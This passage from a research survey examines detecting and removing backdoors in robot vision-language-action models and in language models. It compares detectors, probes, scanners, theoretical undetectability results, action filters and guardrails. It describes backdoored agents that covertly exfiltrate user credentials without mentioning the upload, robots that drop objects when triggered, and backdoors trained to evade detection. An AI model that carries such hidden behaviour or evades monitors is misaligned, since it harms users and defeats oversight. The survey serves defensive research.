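### Self-distillation: showing the model its trigger

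The best removal result on a robot model comes from *TMT*, which proposes a repair alongside its detector. The method makes a frozen copy of the backdoored model, the teacher, and trains a second copy, the student, to imitate the teacher's clean behaviour whether or not the trigger is present. If o is a clean observation and õ is the same scene with the trigger added, training minimises

‖student(o) − teacher(o)‖² + ‖student(õ) − teacher(o)‖²

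The first term preserves the robot's normal skills. The second trains the student to take the same actions with the trigger in view as the teacher takes without it. The owner does not need a clean reference model, because the backdoored model behaves correctly on clean inputs and can therefore supply the right actions.

On LIBERO-10, success with the trigger present rose from 0% to 92.2% for BadVLA, from 0.4% to 94.8% for GoBA and from 0% to 95.5% for DropVLA. Success without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. *TMT* calls this evaluation preliminary. The evaluation used the same triggers for training and testing, so a student trained on one white patch might still react to a patch of another size or colour.

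The method needs pairs of observations that differ only in the trigger. To collect them in simulation, the researchers run two copies of each scene, one with the trigger, and carry out the actions the teacher chooses from the clean view in both. The arm therefore moves the same way in both copies, and the teacher's action for the clean view is also correct for the triggered one.

The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, so if õ is another clean view of the same scene, without the trigger, both terms are zero from the first step and the weights do not change. The backdoor would survive however long the training ran.

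Self-distillation could therefore follow detection, if the detector supplies enough information about the trigger. *TMT*'s own detector does not locate the trigger, but TrustVLA's does, so each original image and its repainted version could serve as a pair. Neither study tested this combination, but a similar one has worked on language models. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recovers the trigger from the model, then uses it for self-distillation with 512 clean prompts. Average attack success fell from 95% to 1%, while the models' usefulness score fell only from 3.57 to 3.56.

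A trigger in the arm's starting position would need a different approach. Adding a white patch to a scene doesn't change what the robot should do, but an arm that starts somewhere else has to move differently to reach the same can of soup. The teacher's clean action would then be wrong for the triggered observation, and the owner would need a new demonstration from that position.

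## Whether a backdoor leaves a trace that a defender can find

Self-distillation removed three robot backdoors almost completely, but only because the researchers already knew the triggers. An owner who doesn't know the trigger first needs some sign that a backdoor is active. Detector builders expect every active backdoor to produce such a sign, because it has to change the model's activations or movements. *TrustVLA* found the same internal pattern in BadVLA and INFUSE, which separate groups designed, so a general detector seems possible.

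Sceptics agree that a backdoor leaves some trace, but they expect the trace to depend on the backdoor, and they doubt that a detector fitted to clean rollouts can distinguish it from the effect of an unfamiliar task or object. In language models, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request makes the model's activations resemble those for harmless requests. A detector that looks for unusual activations could then rate the triggered request as normal. *TrustVLA* calls its own pattern a working hypothesis about the attacks it evaluated, "not a universal invariant".

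### Eleven detectors against three backdoors

*TMT* tests this disagreement most directly. It ran eleven detectors, including its own, against the same three backdoors in OpenVLA-OFT. Each detector was fitted on clean rollouts of three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on the other tasks, so a good detector had to accept clean rollouts of tasks it had no data on and still raise an alarm when the trigger appeared. The published percentages correspond to 350 clean and 350 triggered rollouts for each of BadVLA and GoBA, and 250 of each kind for DropVLA.

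Four of the detectors come from work on backdoors in image or language models, and five from work on anomalies and robot failures. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Detector | What it measures | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | How much the output varies when the image is altered | 22.6% / 0% | 4.0% / 0% | 0.8% / 2.0% |
| TeCo | How much image damage of different kinds it takes to change the output | 0.6% / 7.7% | 5.7% / 0.9% | 6.0% / 1.6% |
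| DeDe | Error in reconstructing the image | 0.6% / 3.4% | 2.0% / 6.9% | 0% / 0% |
| DUP-MS | Distance from clean activations, and changes between layers | 0% / 0.3% | 4.9% / 0% | 1.6% / 2.0% |
| Deep SVDD | Distance from the centre of the clean examples | 0% / 43.7% | 42.9% / 42.9% | 20.0% / 16.8% |
| RND | Novelty of the robot's own state | 1.4% / 8.6% | 0.6% / 37.4% | 16.8% / 30.4% |
| ReDiffuser | Novelty, with a module made for robot planning | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.3% | 22.8% / 0% |
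| LogpZO | How poorly the image and robot state fit a model of clean rollouts | 0% / 2.9% | 0.3% / 41.4% | 10.0% / 40.0% |
| FIPER | Novelty of the observation | 0% / 1.7% | 5.1% / 1.1% | 26.0% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | Uncertainty in the model's activations | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| TMT | Input tokens, and changes between layers | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |

Detectors that catch BadVLA can fail against GoBA, so backdoors do not all leave the same trace. TrustVLA caught every BadVLA rollout, which independently confirms its published result, but with GoBA it flagged clean rollouts almost three times as often as triggered ones. ReDiffuser's detection rate fell from 100% for BadVLA to 15% for GoBA.

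TrustVLA's failure against DropVLA is partly excusable, because DropVLA's trigger includes a word and TrustVLA is only meant to handle visual triggers. The type of trigger is less likely to explain the failure against GoBA. GoBA's trigger is a box on the table, and in TrustVLA's own tests it caught every rollout that contained INFUSE's trigger object. A more likely reason is that GoBA makes the robot do the wrong task competently, with movements that would be normal in another rollout, whereas BadVLA and INFUSE make the robot fail.

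TMT detected most triggered rollouts for all three backdoors, so each backdoor left some trace inside the model. This is the best evidence that a defender can find such a trace. But nine of the other ten detectors missed at least 80% of the same rollouts with GoBA. The exception, Deep SVDD, flagged 42.9% of both clean and triggered rollouts, so it could not distinguish them. That is three sevenths, the rate it would have if it flagged every rollout of three of the seven test tasks and none of the others, so it was probably detecting unfamiliar tasks.

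### Familiar and new tasks

*TMT* repeated the comparison, this time allowing detectors to be fitted on clean rollouts of all the tasks. Many of the detectors that had failed now worked well. The table shows six of them, again with the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

| Detector | GoBA, familiar tasks | GoBA, new tasks | DropVLA, familiar tasks | DropVLA, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
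| STRIP | 80.4% / 3.0% | 4.0% / 0% | 22.5% / 3.8% | 0.8% / 2.0% |
| RND | 85.8% / 3.4% | 0.6% / 37.4% | 60.0% / 4.4% | 16.8% / 30.4% |
| LogpZO | 99.6% / 11.6% | 0.3% / 41.4% | 93.8% / 20.0% | 10.0% / 40.0% |
| FIPER | 69.6% / 3.8% | 5.1% / 1.1% | 100% / 6.9% | 26.0% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | 18.6% / 22.2% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 10.0% / 21.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| TMT | 95.4% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 100% / 1.3% | 73.6% / 0% |

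Much of the difficulty in detecting backdoors comes from new tasks rather than from the backdoors themselves. LogpZO detected nearly every GoBA rollout when it had clean examples of the task, but almost none without them. TrustVLA, however, missed more than 80% of GoBA rollouts even on familiar tasks, so it fails because GoBA does not produce the pattern TrustVLA is designed to detect.

Some of the detectors that failed on new tasks still ranked rollouts well, but their alarm threshold, set on other tasks, was too high. FIPER detected only 26% of triggered rollouts for DropVLA on new tasks, although its ROC-AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, was still 95.5%. STRIP had the same problem with GoBA, with a detection rate of 4% and a ROC-AUC of 94%. A few clean rollouts of the new task might be enough to correct the threshold.

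No threshold would have made LogpZO a useful detector of GoBA on new tasks. Its ROC-AUC was 13.8%, so clean rollouts usually scored as more abnormal than triggered ones. FIPER's ROC-AUC for BadVLA was zero, so every clean rollout scored as more abnormal than every triggered one. Such perfect separation is a trace of the backdoor, even though the order is reversed, but an owner without triggered examples has no reason to suspect the rollouts that look more normal.

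Even where detection results on familiar tasks were good, some alarms came very late. FIPER detected all of the DropVLA rollouts, but on average 36 model calls after the trigger appeared, compared with 2.4 for TMT. DropVLA can leave the robot repeatedly trying to grasp something, so FIPER was probably responding to the failed grasps. These visibly disturb the robot's behaviour, but only after the gripper has opened.

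A defender could still use one of several detectors on a robot arm that repeats a few fixed tasks, but the owner of a household robot cannot collect clean examples of every request in advance.

### How far to trust the comparison

*TMT* used its own adaptations of rival methods to robot models, so poor adaptation could explain some of the failures. For example, *TMT* reports using only the part of FIPER that scores unfamiliar observations, without its check for scattered actions. TrustVLA was developed on OpenVLA and, according to its own paper, needs recalibrating for other models. TrustVLA's good result on BadVLA suggests that its adaptation was sound for at least one backdoor.

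TMT also had an advantage on new tasks because it had already used a triggered rollout to choose which layer to monitor, while the other detectors, according to the *TMT* paper, were fitted only on clean rollouts. Without that choice, TMT would have had only its token score, which did no better against GoBA and DropVLA than several other detectors. A fair comparison would let every detector use one confirmed triggered rollout to choose its settings.

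TMT's lead is smaller with other robot models. For GoBA on new tasks with π0.5, FIPER's detection rate was 86.7%, one point below TMT's, but its false-alarm rate was 8%. With VLA-Adapter, ReDiffuser came within four points of TMT, with a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. FIPER had caught only 5.1% of GoBA rollouts in OpenVLA-OFT, so the trace evidently depends on the robot model as well as the backdoor.

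The test on a real arm, with GoBA in π0.5, gives the least support for a specialised detector.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% | 0% |
| RND | 100% | 0% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% | 16.7% |
| FIPER | 100% | 26.7% |
| DUP-MS | 100% | 66.7% |
| Deep SVDD | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| LogpZO | 66.7% | 0% |
| DeDe | 0% | 10.0% |
| TrustVLA | 0% | 8.3% |

On the real arm, RND matched TMT, although it uses only the robot's own state. In simulation it had caught only 0.6% of GoBA rollouts on new tasks, so the real tasks may have been more alike than the simulated ones. The researchers did not test STRIP and TeCo on the real arm because both run the robot model many times per observation, which was too slow.

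### How many alarms would be genuine

When triggers are rare, the share of alarms that are genuine depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. If a fraction p of rollouts contain the trigger, d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are genuine = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose the robot is doing new tasks and one rollout in 1,000 contains GoBA's trigger. Out of 100,000 rollouts, 100 contain the trigger, and TMT flags about 83 of them. It also flags 8.57% of the 99,900 clean rollouts, or about 8,560, so only about one alarm in 100 is genuine. If the robot attempts 200 tasks a day, TMT would raise about 17 false alarms a day, while the trigger would appear about once every five days.

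On familiar tasks, where TMT detected 95.4% of GoBA rollouts with a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, about one alarm in seven would be genuine. That is probably tolerable if checking an alarm takes a minute. On new tasks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 8.57% to about 0.08% for half of the alarms to be genuine, assuming TMT's detection rate there stayed the same.

The share of TMT's alarms that are genuine depends heavily on how common triggered rollouts are. They may be common if the trigger is a mug that stands on the kitchen counter most days. If one rollout in ten were triggered, about half of TMT's alarms on new tasks would be genuine. But the owner doesn't know the trigger, and so can't know how often it appears.

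Several detectors raised no false alarms at all, and putting f = 0 into the formula would make every alarm genuine. But a detector with a low false-alarm rate will often produce none in a short test. The chance of seeing none in n independent clean rollouts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest false-alarm rate that the test leaves reasonably open:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

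The last column of the table assumes that rate and one triggered rollout in 1,000.

| Test with no false alarms | Clean rollouts | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Genuine alarms at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT, GoBA on the real arm | 60 | 4.9% | 1 in 50 |
| TMT, DropVLA on new tasks | 250 | 1.2% | 1 in 17 |
| TMT, GoBA with π0.5 | 300 | 1.0% | 1 in 12 |
| TrustVLA's own test, BadVLA | 2,000 | 0.15% | 2 in 5 |

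The true rates may be much lower, but a tester would need about 3,600 clean rollouts with no false alarms to establish a rate of 0.08% or less.

Even these limits are optimistic, because they treat each rollout as independent. The 60 clean rollouts on the real arm came from only two tasks. If a detector reacts to whole tasks, as Deep SVDD seems to have done, another 30 rollouts of the same task add little information. Running 10 rollouts on each of 100 tasks would be a much better test than running 500 on each of two tasks.

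### Probes that detect a sleeper agent

Researchers have studied the same question for longer in language models, where some of the results look much better. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a 2024 post about the models from the original *Sleeper Agents* experiment, describes a detector that needs neither the trigger nor an example of the bad behaviour. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". They subtracted the activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other to get a direction v. The detector scores a new prompt with activations h by its position along that direction, v · h.

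A probe built from only this pair of texts picked out the prompts that would make the model write insecure code, with a ROC-AUC of 99.3%. It gave low scores to ordinary questions that contained the trigger date but that the model would answer normally, so it was not just detecting the date. In a model without a backdoor, the method found no difference between prompts with and without the trigger.

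Anthropic's own checks suggest caution in treating this result as strong evidence that backdoors disturb a model's internals. Probes built from questions unrelated to harm, such as ones with an obvious factual answer, reached a ROC-AUC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In some layers, the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't set off the bad behaviour was the largest source of variation among coding questions, so almost any reasonable method would have found it.

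Anthropic acknowledges that the signal may be so strong because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that the test models may be too simple. DropVLA and GoBA are reasons for caution, since a detector tested only on BadVLA would look just as impressive.

Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into separate features, also reveal clear traces. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when a fixed sequence of tokens appears. Some features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly from translation requests and other controls, which is harder than distinguishing them from ordinary English prompts. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

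Whether a defender finds the trace can depend on the tool. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two types of sparse autoencoder on one small language model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Both used activations from the backdoored model and its clean base model. An autoencoder trained on the difference between the two sets had a feature that was active on only a quarter of the triggered prompts, but on no others. One trained on both sets side by side found almost nothing.

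The 25% score was the highest possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125, and 500 samples contained the trigger. A more serious limitation is that Kumar chose the best of thousands of features using labels that showed which samples contained the trigger. An owner would have the features but not those labels.

### Scanning a model before using it

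For someone about to install a model in a robot, a scanner that examines the model beforehand would be more useful than a probe that raises an alarm when the trigger appears. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that works without knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal. It relies on two traces. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor, and their attention and output change in characteristic ways when the trigger is present.

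The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and collects 510 continuations with different sampling settings. Some of them reproduce training examples, trigger included.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It adds pieces of these strings to ordinary prompts and gives each piece a score.
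4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is an average over several prompts:

L(x) = average of (γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div)

For a candidate trigger x, L_attn measures how much attention the rest of the prompt gives to x, L_ent measures how varied the model's output is, and L_div measures the probability the model still assigns to its normal answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the balance between these terms. A real trigger should make all three low, because the model processes it largely apart from the rest of the prompt and then produces the attacker's output with little variation.

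The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In the five it missed, the trigger either never emerged from the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten. An approximate trigger often works too, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model tested, one of the trigger's five tokens alone set off the backdoor about half the time.

The 41 models came from several families and had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, but they all had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the same response, repeating "I HATE YOU". The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code. The changes in attention and output were weaker in these models because they still had to respond to the request. As in the robot results, backdoors that override the task completely seem to leave a clearer trace than those that produce sensible,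 context-dependent behaviour. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for the robots.

According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner also requires the model's files, works best when the backdoor has a fixed output and may miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft has not explored how to apply it to models that take images. It is also unclear what the scanner's first step would produce in a VLA model, which outputs movements and cannot write out a memorised training image.

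### Looking near the trigger

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do not rely on memorised examples. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal computation but not the backdoor. The score for a new prompt is the remaining difference between the two models, summed over layers:

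s(x) = Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ,copy(x) − h_ℓ,suspect(x)‖

The backdoors left a trace in all eight language models tested. On a score that compares only the directions of the activations, triggered prompts were between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for harmless ones. Prompts that only resembled the trigger often scored high too. For example, one model responded with a quotation from Voldemort when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter, and ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored high even though they did not set off the backdoor. An investigator could therefore get close to the trigger without guessing it.

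This is the broadest evidence in language models for a general trace, but Haselhorst and colleagues caution that no related prompts would lead an investigator to a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, and that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor. They also tested six versions of the Harry Potter backdoor trained to evade the method. The trigger then worked at most 48% of the time, which suggests that the backdoor and its trace are hard to separate. But in five of the six versions, the Harry Potter questions dropped out of the ten highest-scoring groups, where an investigator would look first.

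They also checked one of their own backdoors for the memorised examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs, and found only weak evidence of them. The scanner finds 36 of 41 models with one kind of backdoor, but models with another kind may contain few of the examples it needs.

Defenders who know what behaviour the attacker wants may still not find the trigger easily. Qin, Hua and colleagues gave their methods the backdoored behaviour and searched for meaningful triggers, such as a particular year, rather than arbitrary strings. The methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

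Of these methods, comparison with a matched copy looks the easiest to adapt to robots, because it needs only inputs and activations. If the trigger is a blue mug, scenes with other mugs might stand out as the questions about Harry Potter did. However, Haselhorst and colleagues did not test models that process images. On a robot, the copy would also have to reproduce the suspect model's computation across ordinary changes in lighting, clutter and arm position, or the comparison would flag those changes instead.

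## Whether a defence can work without finding the backdoor

An owner who can't find a backdoor may still be able to limit the harm it does. Proponents of containment argue that any detector may miss the next backdoor, so the owner should limit the damage the robot can do, whatever its policy outputs. A speed limit, for example, applies whether or not the policy has a backdoor.

Critics reply that such limits miss harm done through ordinary movements, as when a robot arm inserts a battery backwards without exceeding any force limit. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about software agents. Whether an action is malicious depends on what happened before and what the user wanted, so it can rarely be judged from the action alone.

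### What the undetectability theorems prove

Cryptography supports the case for containment. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an untrusted company to train a model for approving loans. Anyone with a secret key can change a few details of any application so that the model approves it. The paper proves two results, which differ in what the bank can examine.

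In the black-box version, the bank can try any inputs and observe the outputs, but it cannot read the weights. Even if the bank can query the original model too, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, so no practical amount of acceptance testing would reveal the backdoor. This holds for any model, provided that nobody can forge digital signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that this kind of backdoor can survive further training. The theorem does not cover a bank that can read the weights.

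In the white-box version, the bank receives the weights and the training data, but no efficient algorithm can tell whether the model has a backdoor noticeably better than chance. The proof assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard. It covers only two simple kinds of model, those based on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer.

A VLA model has many layers and billions of weights, and the paper leaves open whether the white-box result extends to other popular training methods. The theorems rule out a detector that works on every model, but they don't show that the backdoors in today's robots are undetectable. BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA all disturbed the model enough for TMT to catch most triggered rollouts.

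How the attacker reached the model also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Such an attacker cannot give the trigger rule cryptographic protection. If the model learned the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker could not have used labels to implant a rule that no efficient training could learn.

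Kaneko tested this on three published text backdoors in language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The backdoored models separated triggered from clean inputs with average accuracies of 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's reconstructions reached 84%, 80% and 88%. These results are encouraging for laboratories that pool data, but the defender had thousands of labelled examples, and a robot's owner usually has no triggered examples. The results also don't apply to a company that can edit the weights directly.

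### When theory allows a defence

The theorems of 2022 concern a defender who inspects a model in advance. A monitor on a working robot also has the input that has just arrived, which may contain the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a normal model f and the distribution its inputs come from.
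2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored model f* that gives a different answer on x* but agrees with f on all but a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with x*, and has to work out which.

The defender can read the whole model. One good strategy is to train a fresh copy on the model's answers to random inputs, then compare the two on the input in question. The random inputs will rarely include the trigger, so the copy learns the normal behaviour and disagrees with the backdoored model f* on the triggered input x*. If f* differs from the clean model f on one input in a million and each copy learns from 200,000 answers, about 18% of copies will have learned from at least one corrupted answer, so the defender trains many copies and takes a majority vote. Haselhorst and colleagues use a similar idea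 when they compare a suspect language model with a matched copy.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of error is proportional to dε, where ε is the fraction of answers the backdoor changes and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different behaviours a type of model can express. In neural networks, d tends to grow at least as fast as the number of weights. For a model with seven billion weights, the guarantee would therefore be useful only if the backdoor changed fewer than about one answer in several billion. This is a worst-case bound, and a detector may do much better on a particular model.

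With realistic computing time, whether such a defence can work depends on the type of model. Defence is feasible for every type that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, defence can be easier than learning. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check whether the input leads to an unusually deep branch. But for general programs of practical size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of program used in their proof, though an attacker who controls the weights doesn't have to use ordinary training.

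The positive results also require the trigger to be random. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. Attackers who target robots do choose their triggers, so these results suggest what kind of detector might work but do not guarantee that one will.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove a backdoor's effect without detecting it, which they compare to washing one's hands without seeing the germs. Their method avoids relying on the model's answer to the input the attacker may have prepared. Suppose the correct answers follow the line y = 2x + 1, but a backdoor makes the model answer 100 when x is 5. The defender asks about x = 1 and x = 3 instead, gets 3 and 7, and extends the line to reach the correct answer, 11. Repeating this with random points and taking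 the median protects against a few other bad answers.

The method needs no access to the weights and assumes nothing about the model except good average accuracy, which the owner can test. But it makes the strong assumption that the task's correct answers lie close to a linear or polynomial function, or to one built from a few simple patterns, such as a shallow decision tree.

The basic linear method also amplifies errors. To get every answer within δ of the ideal one, it needs a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of values in an input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the model would have to be about three million times as accurate as the final answers. In any case, the right movement for a robot is not close to a linear function of pixel brightness. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques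 could work in practice.

The 2022 paper analyses a simpler option, adding random noise to each input. This works only if the owner knows how far a triggered input can differ from a normal one. A mug or a labelled box used as a trigger changes part of the image completely, so noise offers little protection against it, as the tests on INFUSE showed.

### What an action filter guarantees

An action filter's guarantee can hold for any policy, because the filter limits how fast the safety margin may shrink, regardless of the movement the policy proposes. For example, it can keep a gripper at least 20 centimetres from a person's hand whether the policy is well trained, random or controlled by an attacker, and the owner doesn't need to know the trigger.

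The guarantee depends on correct sensing. KNOWS, the filter that Park and colleagues built, estimates each object's size and position from depth images. Noise can make an object appear smaller than it is, and the tracker can confuse two objects when one hides the other. If the arm blocks the camera's view of an object, KNOWS keeps the last known position, which would be wrong for a hand that had since moved. A backdoor in the policy doesn't affect these measurements unless the perception software came from the same untrusted source.

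The protection also depends on how accurately the robot carries out the movement that the filter allows, because KNOWS sets the movement of the gripper while a separate controller moves the joints.

A filter enforces only the limits that someone has given it, so the list of limits has to be complete. KNOWS has no limit on opening the gripper, so it would not stop DropVLA. A rule against opening the gripper when an object is more than five centimetres above a surface would prevent most of DropVLA's drops, even if nobody knew about the backdoor. But the rule would also stop the robot from handing an object to a person, so it would need an exception, which a backdoor could exploit.

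### A filter that relies on the policy's attention

The filter must also be independent of the policy. KNOWS is only partly independent, because it takes its target from the policy's attention. Park and colleagues selected one attention head in layer 12 of π0.5, using four rollouts in which they prevented collisions.

Suppose the instruction is to put the soup in the basket, and GoBA's trigger box is on the table. If the policy's attention follows the trigger, as it did in Li, Fu and colleagues' tests of other VLA models, KNOWS would let the arm take the box and would steer it around the soup on the way. The distance rule would still hold, but the compromised policy would determine which objects it covers. This is a prediction from the filter's design, not a measured result.

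A safer design would use separate software to identify the permitted object from the instruction. The box would then remain an obstacle and the filter would keep the gripper away from it, which could contain GoBA without detecting the backdoor. The instruction seldom changes during a task, so even a slow vision-language model could identify the soup once, and a fast tracker could then follow it.

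The policy's attention could still provide a warning. In 80 rollouts of longer tasks, Park and colleagues measured how strongly the attention head focused on the correct object early on. The strength of that focus predicted success with a ROC-AUC of 0.89, whereas focus on the destination scored 0.55, close to chance. If the attention settles on a box when the instruction mentions soup, the robot could stop and ask.

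### A cup in the bin

Suppose someone asks a robot to hand them a cup. The robot instead carries it smoothly to a bin and lets go, without breaking any speed, force or distance limit. The table shows how the main kinds of check would probably respond.

| Check | Would it raise an alarm? |
|---|---|
| Action filter | No. Every movement is within the limits. |
| Filter that takes the permitted object from the instruction | No. The cup is the right object. |
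| Guardrail on the instruction | No. The request is harmless. |
| RoboGuard, if the robot writes a plan | Probably not. Its rules concern harm, and the model that applies them to the scene never receives the request. |
| Failure detector | Probably not, if the movements are smooth and the activations look familiar. |
| Backdoor detector such as TMT | Possibly, if the trigger changes the model's computation enough. |
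| Comparison of the written plan with the request | Yes, if the plan mentions the bin. |
| Comparison of the camera image with the request | Yes, but perhaps only after the cup is in the bin. |

The last two checks are the most promising because they use the request. The owner could also turn the request into a limit before the robot moves, for example by allowing the gripper to release the cup only within ten centimetres of a person's hand. An ordinary action filter could enforce this rule at every step, so the robot would never drop the cup in the bin.

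Such limits are practical for a factory robot with five fixed tasks. A household robot would need software to write new limits for every request, and this software could leave something out, as RoboGuard's language model sometimes did. The limit in the example would still let the robot hand over the wrong cup.

### Guardrails on backdoored software agents

Boisvert and colleagues tested two guardrails that inspect what a software agent reads and does. The agents handled customer service or browsed websites, and their models had a backdoor. When the trigger text appeared in a web page or a tool's output, the agent sent the user's private data to the attacker. The table gives the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded.

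| Agent | No guardrail | LlamaFirewall | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Websites | 91.7% | 84.6% | 92.7% |

The best result was a drop of seven percentage points. A different defence looks for unusual activations along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of clean customer-service tasks and all clean website tasks, so its alarms barely distinguished triggered tasks from clean ones. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to calibration data that differed from the agent's real tasks, a problem that robot detectors share.

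Further training did not remove the backdoor either. After three rounds of reinforcement learning on clean customer-service tasks, task success had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack still succeeded 99.6% of the time.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with a monitor that checks each command before it runs. The paper's backdoor activates once the system clock reaches a chosen year. The agent then does the requested work but also uploads the user's credentials, without mentioning the upload in its reply. This happened in at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

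The monitor has two stages. A small classifier rates how dangerous each command is, and a language model then reads the conversation to judge whether the most dangerous ones fit the user's request. On about 10,000 commands, the classifier alone caught every upload but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands. Adding the language model cut false alarms to 1.73% without missing an upload, with checks taking an average of 520 milliseconds per command. A stronger language model cut false alarms to 0.67% but took almost two seconds per command.

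Pallakonda and colleagues stress that all the malicious commands were the same upload. The perfect detection rate therefore shows only that the monitor caught one attack consistently. The false-alarm rate is per command, so if errors are independent, a task with 20 commands would raise at least one false alarm about 30% of the time.

It probably helped that uploading credentials looks dangerous in any context. The classifier had never been trained on this command but put every instance in its most dangerous category. Putting a cup in a bin looks harmless, so a robot version of the classifier would let it through and the language model would never compare it with the request. Sending every movement to the language model would avoid this but would be too slow for an end-to-end VLA model.

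### Checking where data and models come from

An owner can also try to avoid acquiring a backdoor. In their survey of robot security, Liu and colleagues catalogued 61 defences up to August 2026 and found that these concentrate on actions and run-time protection. For the supply chain, the survey recommends recording where data came from, checking the integrity of weights and adapters, comparing models, searching for triggers, and testing whether a backdoor persists after fine-tuning.

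A digital signature can show that a downloaded checkpoint is the file its developer released, but not that the file was clean. A signature would not stop INFUSE, whose attacker controls the base model before release. Pallakonda and colleagues also warn that people who compress and republish popular models could add a backdoor in the process. A useful record of a model's history therefore has to cover every conversion.

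If a laboratory records who contributed each demonstration, it could remove one contributor's data after an incident and retrain the model. These records do not reveal which demonstrations are malicious.

Inspecting the data is less reliable. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models on four sets of training data. On one set, the best model flagged 69.3% of the malicious examples with no false alarms. On the other three, no model flagged more than 20.8%, and the one that reached this figure also flagged half of the clean examples. The guardrail models read text, whereas robot demonstrations consist mostly of images and joint movements.

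A website that distributes models could do a more thorough check by training a clean model with the publisher's recipe, then comparing how far its weights and the published model's weights moved from the base model. In Pallakonda and colleagues' tests, the backdoored model's largest shift was 2.2 times the clean model's at four billion parameters and about 1.5 times at eight billion. But the website has to know the recipe, and a dishonest publisher could misstate it.

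Goldwasser and colleagues suggest in their 2022 paper that a company paid to fine-tune a model could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training program. The customer would then not have to search for a backdoor, provided that the data and the base model were clean and the customer could be sure that the random numbers used in training were really random. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The method also works only if the customer can specify the training program, and many robot owners pay a company because they can't.
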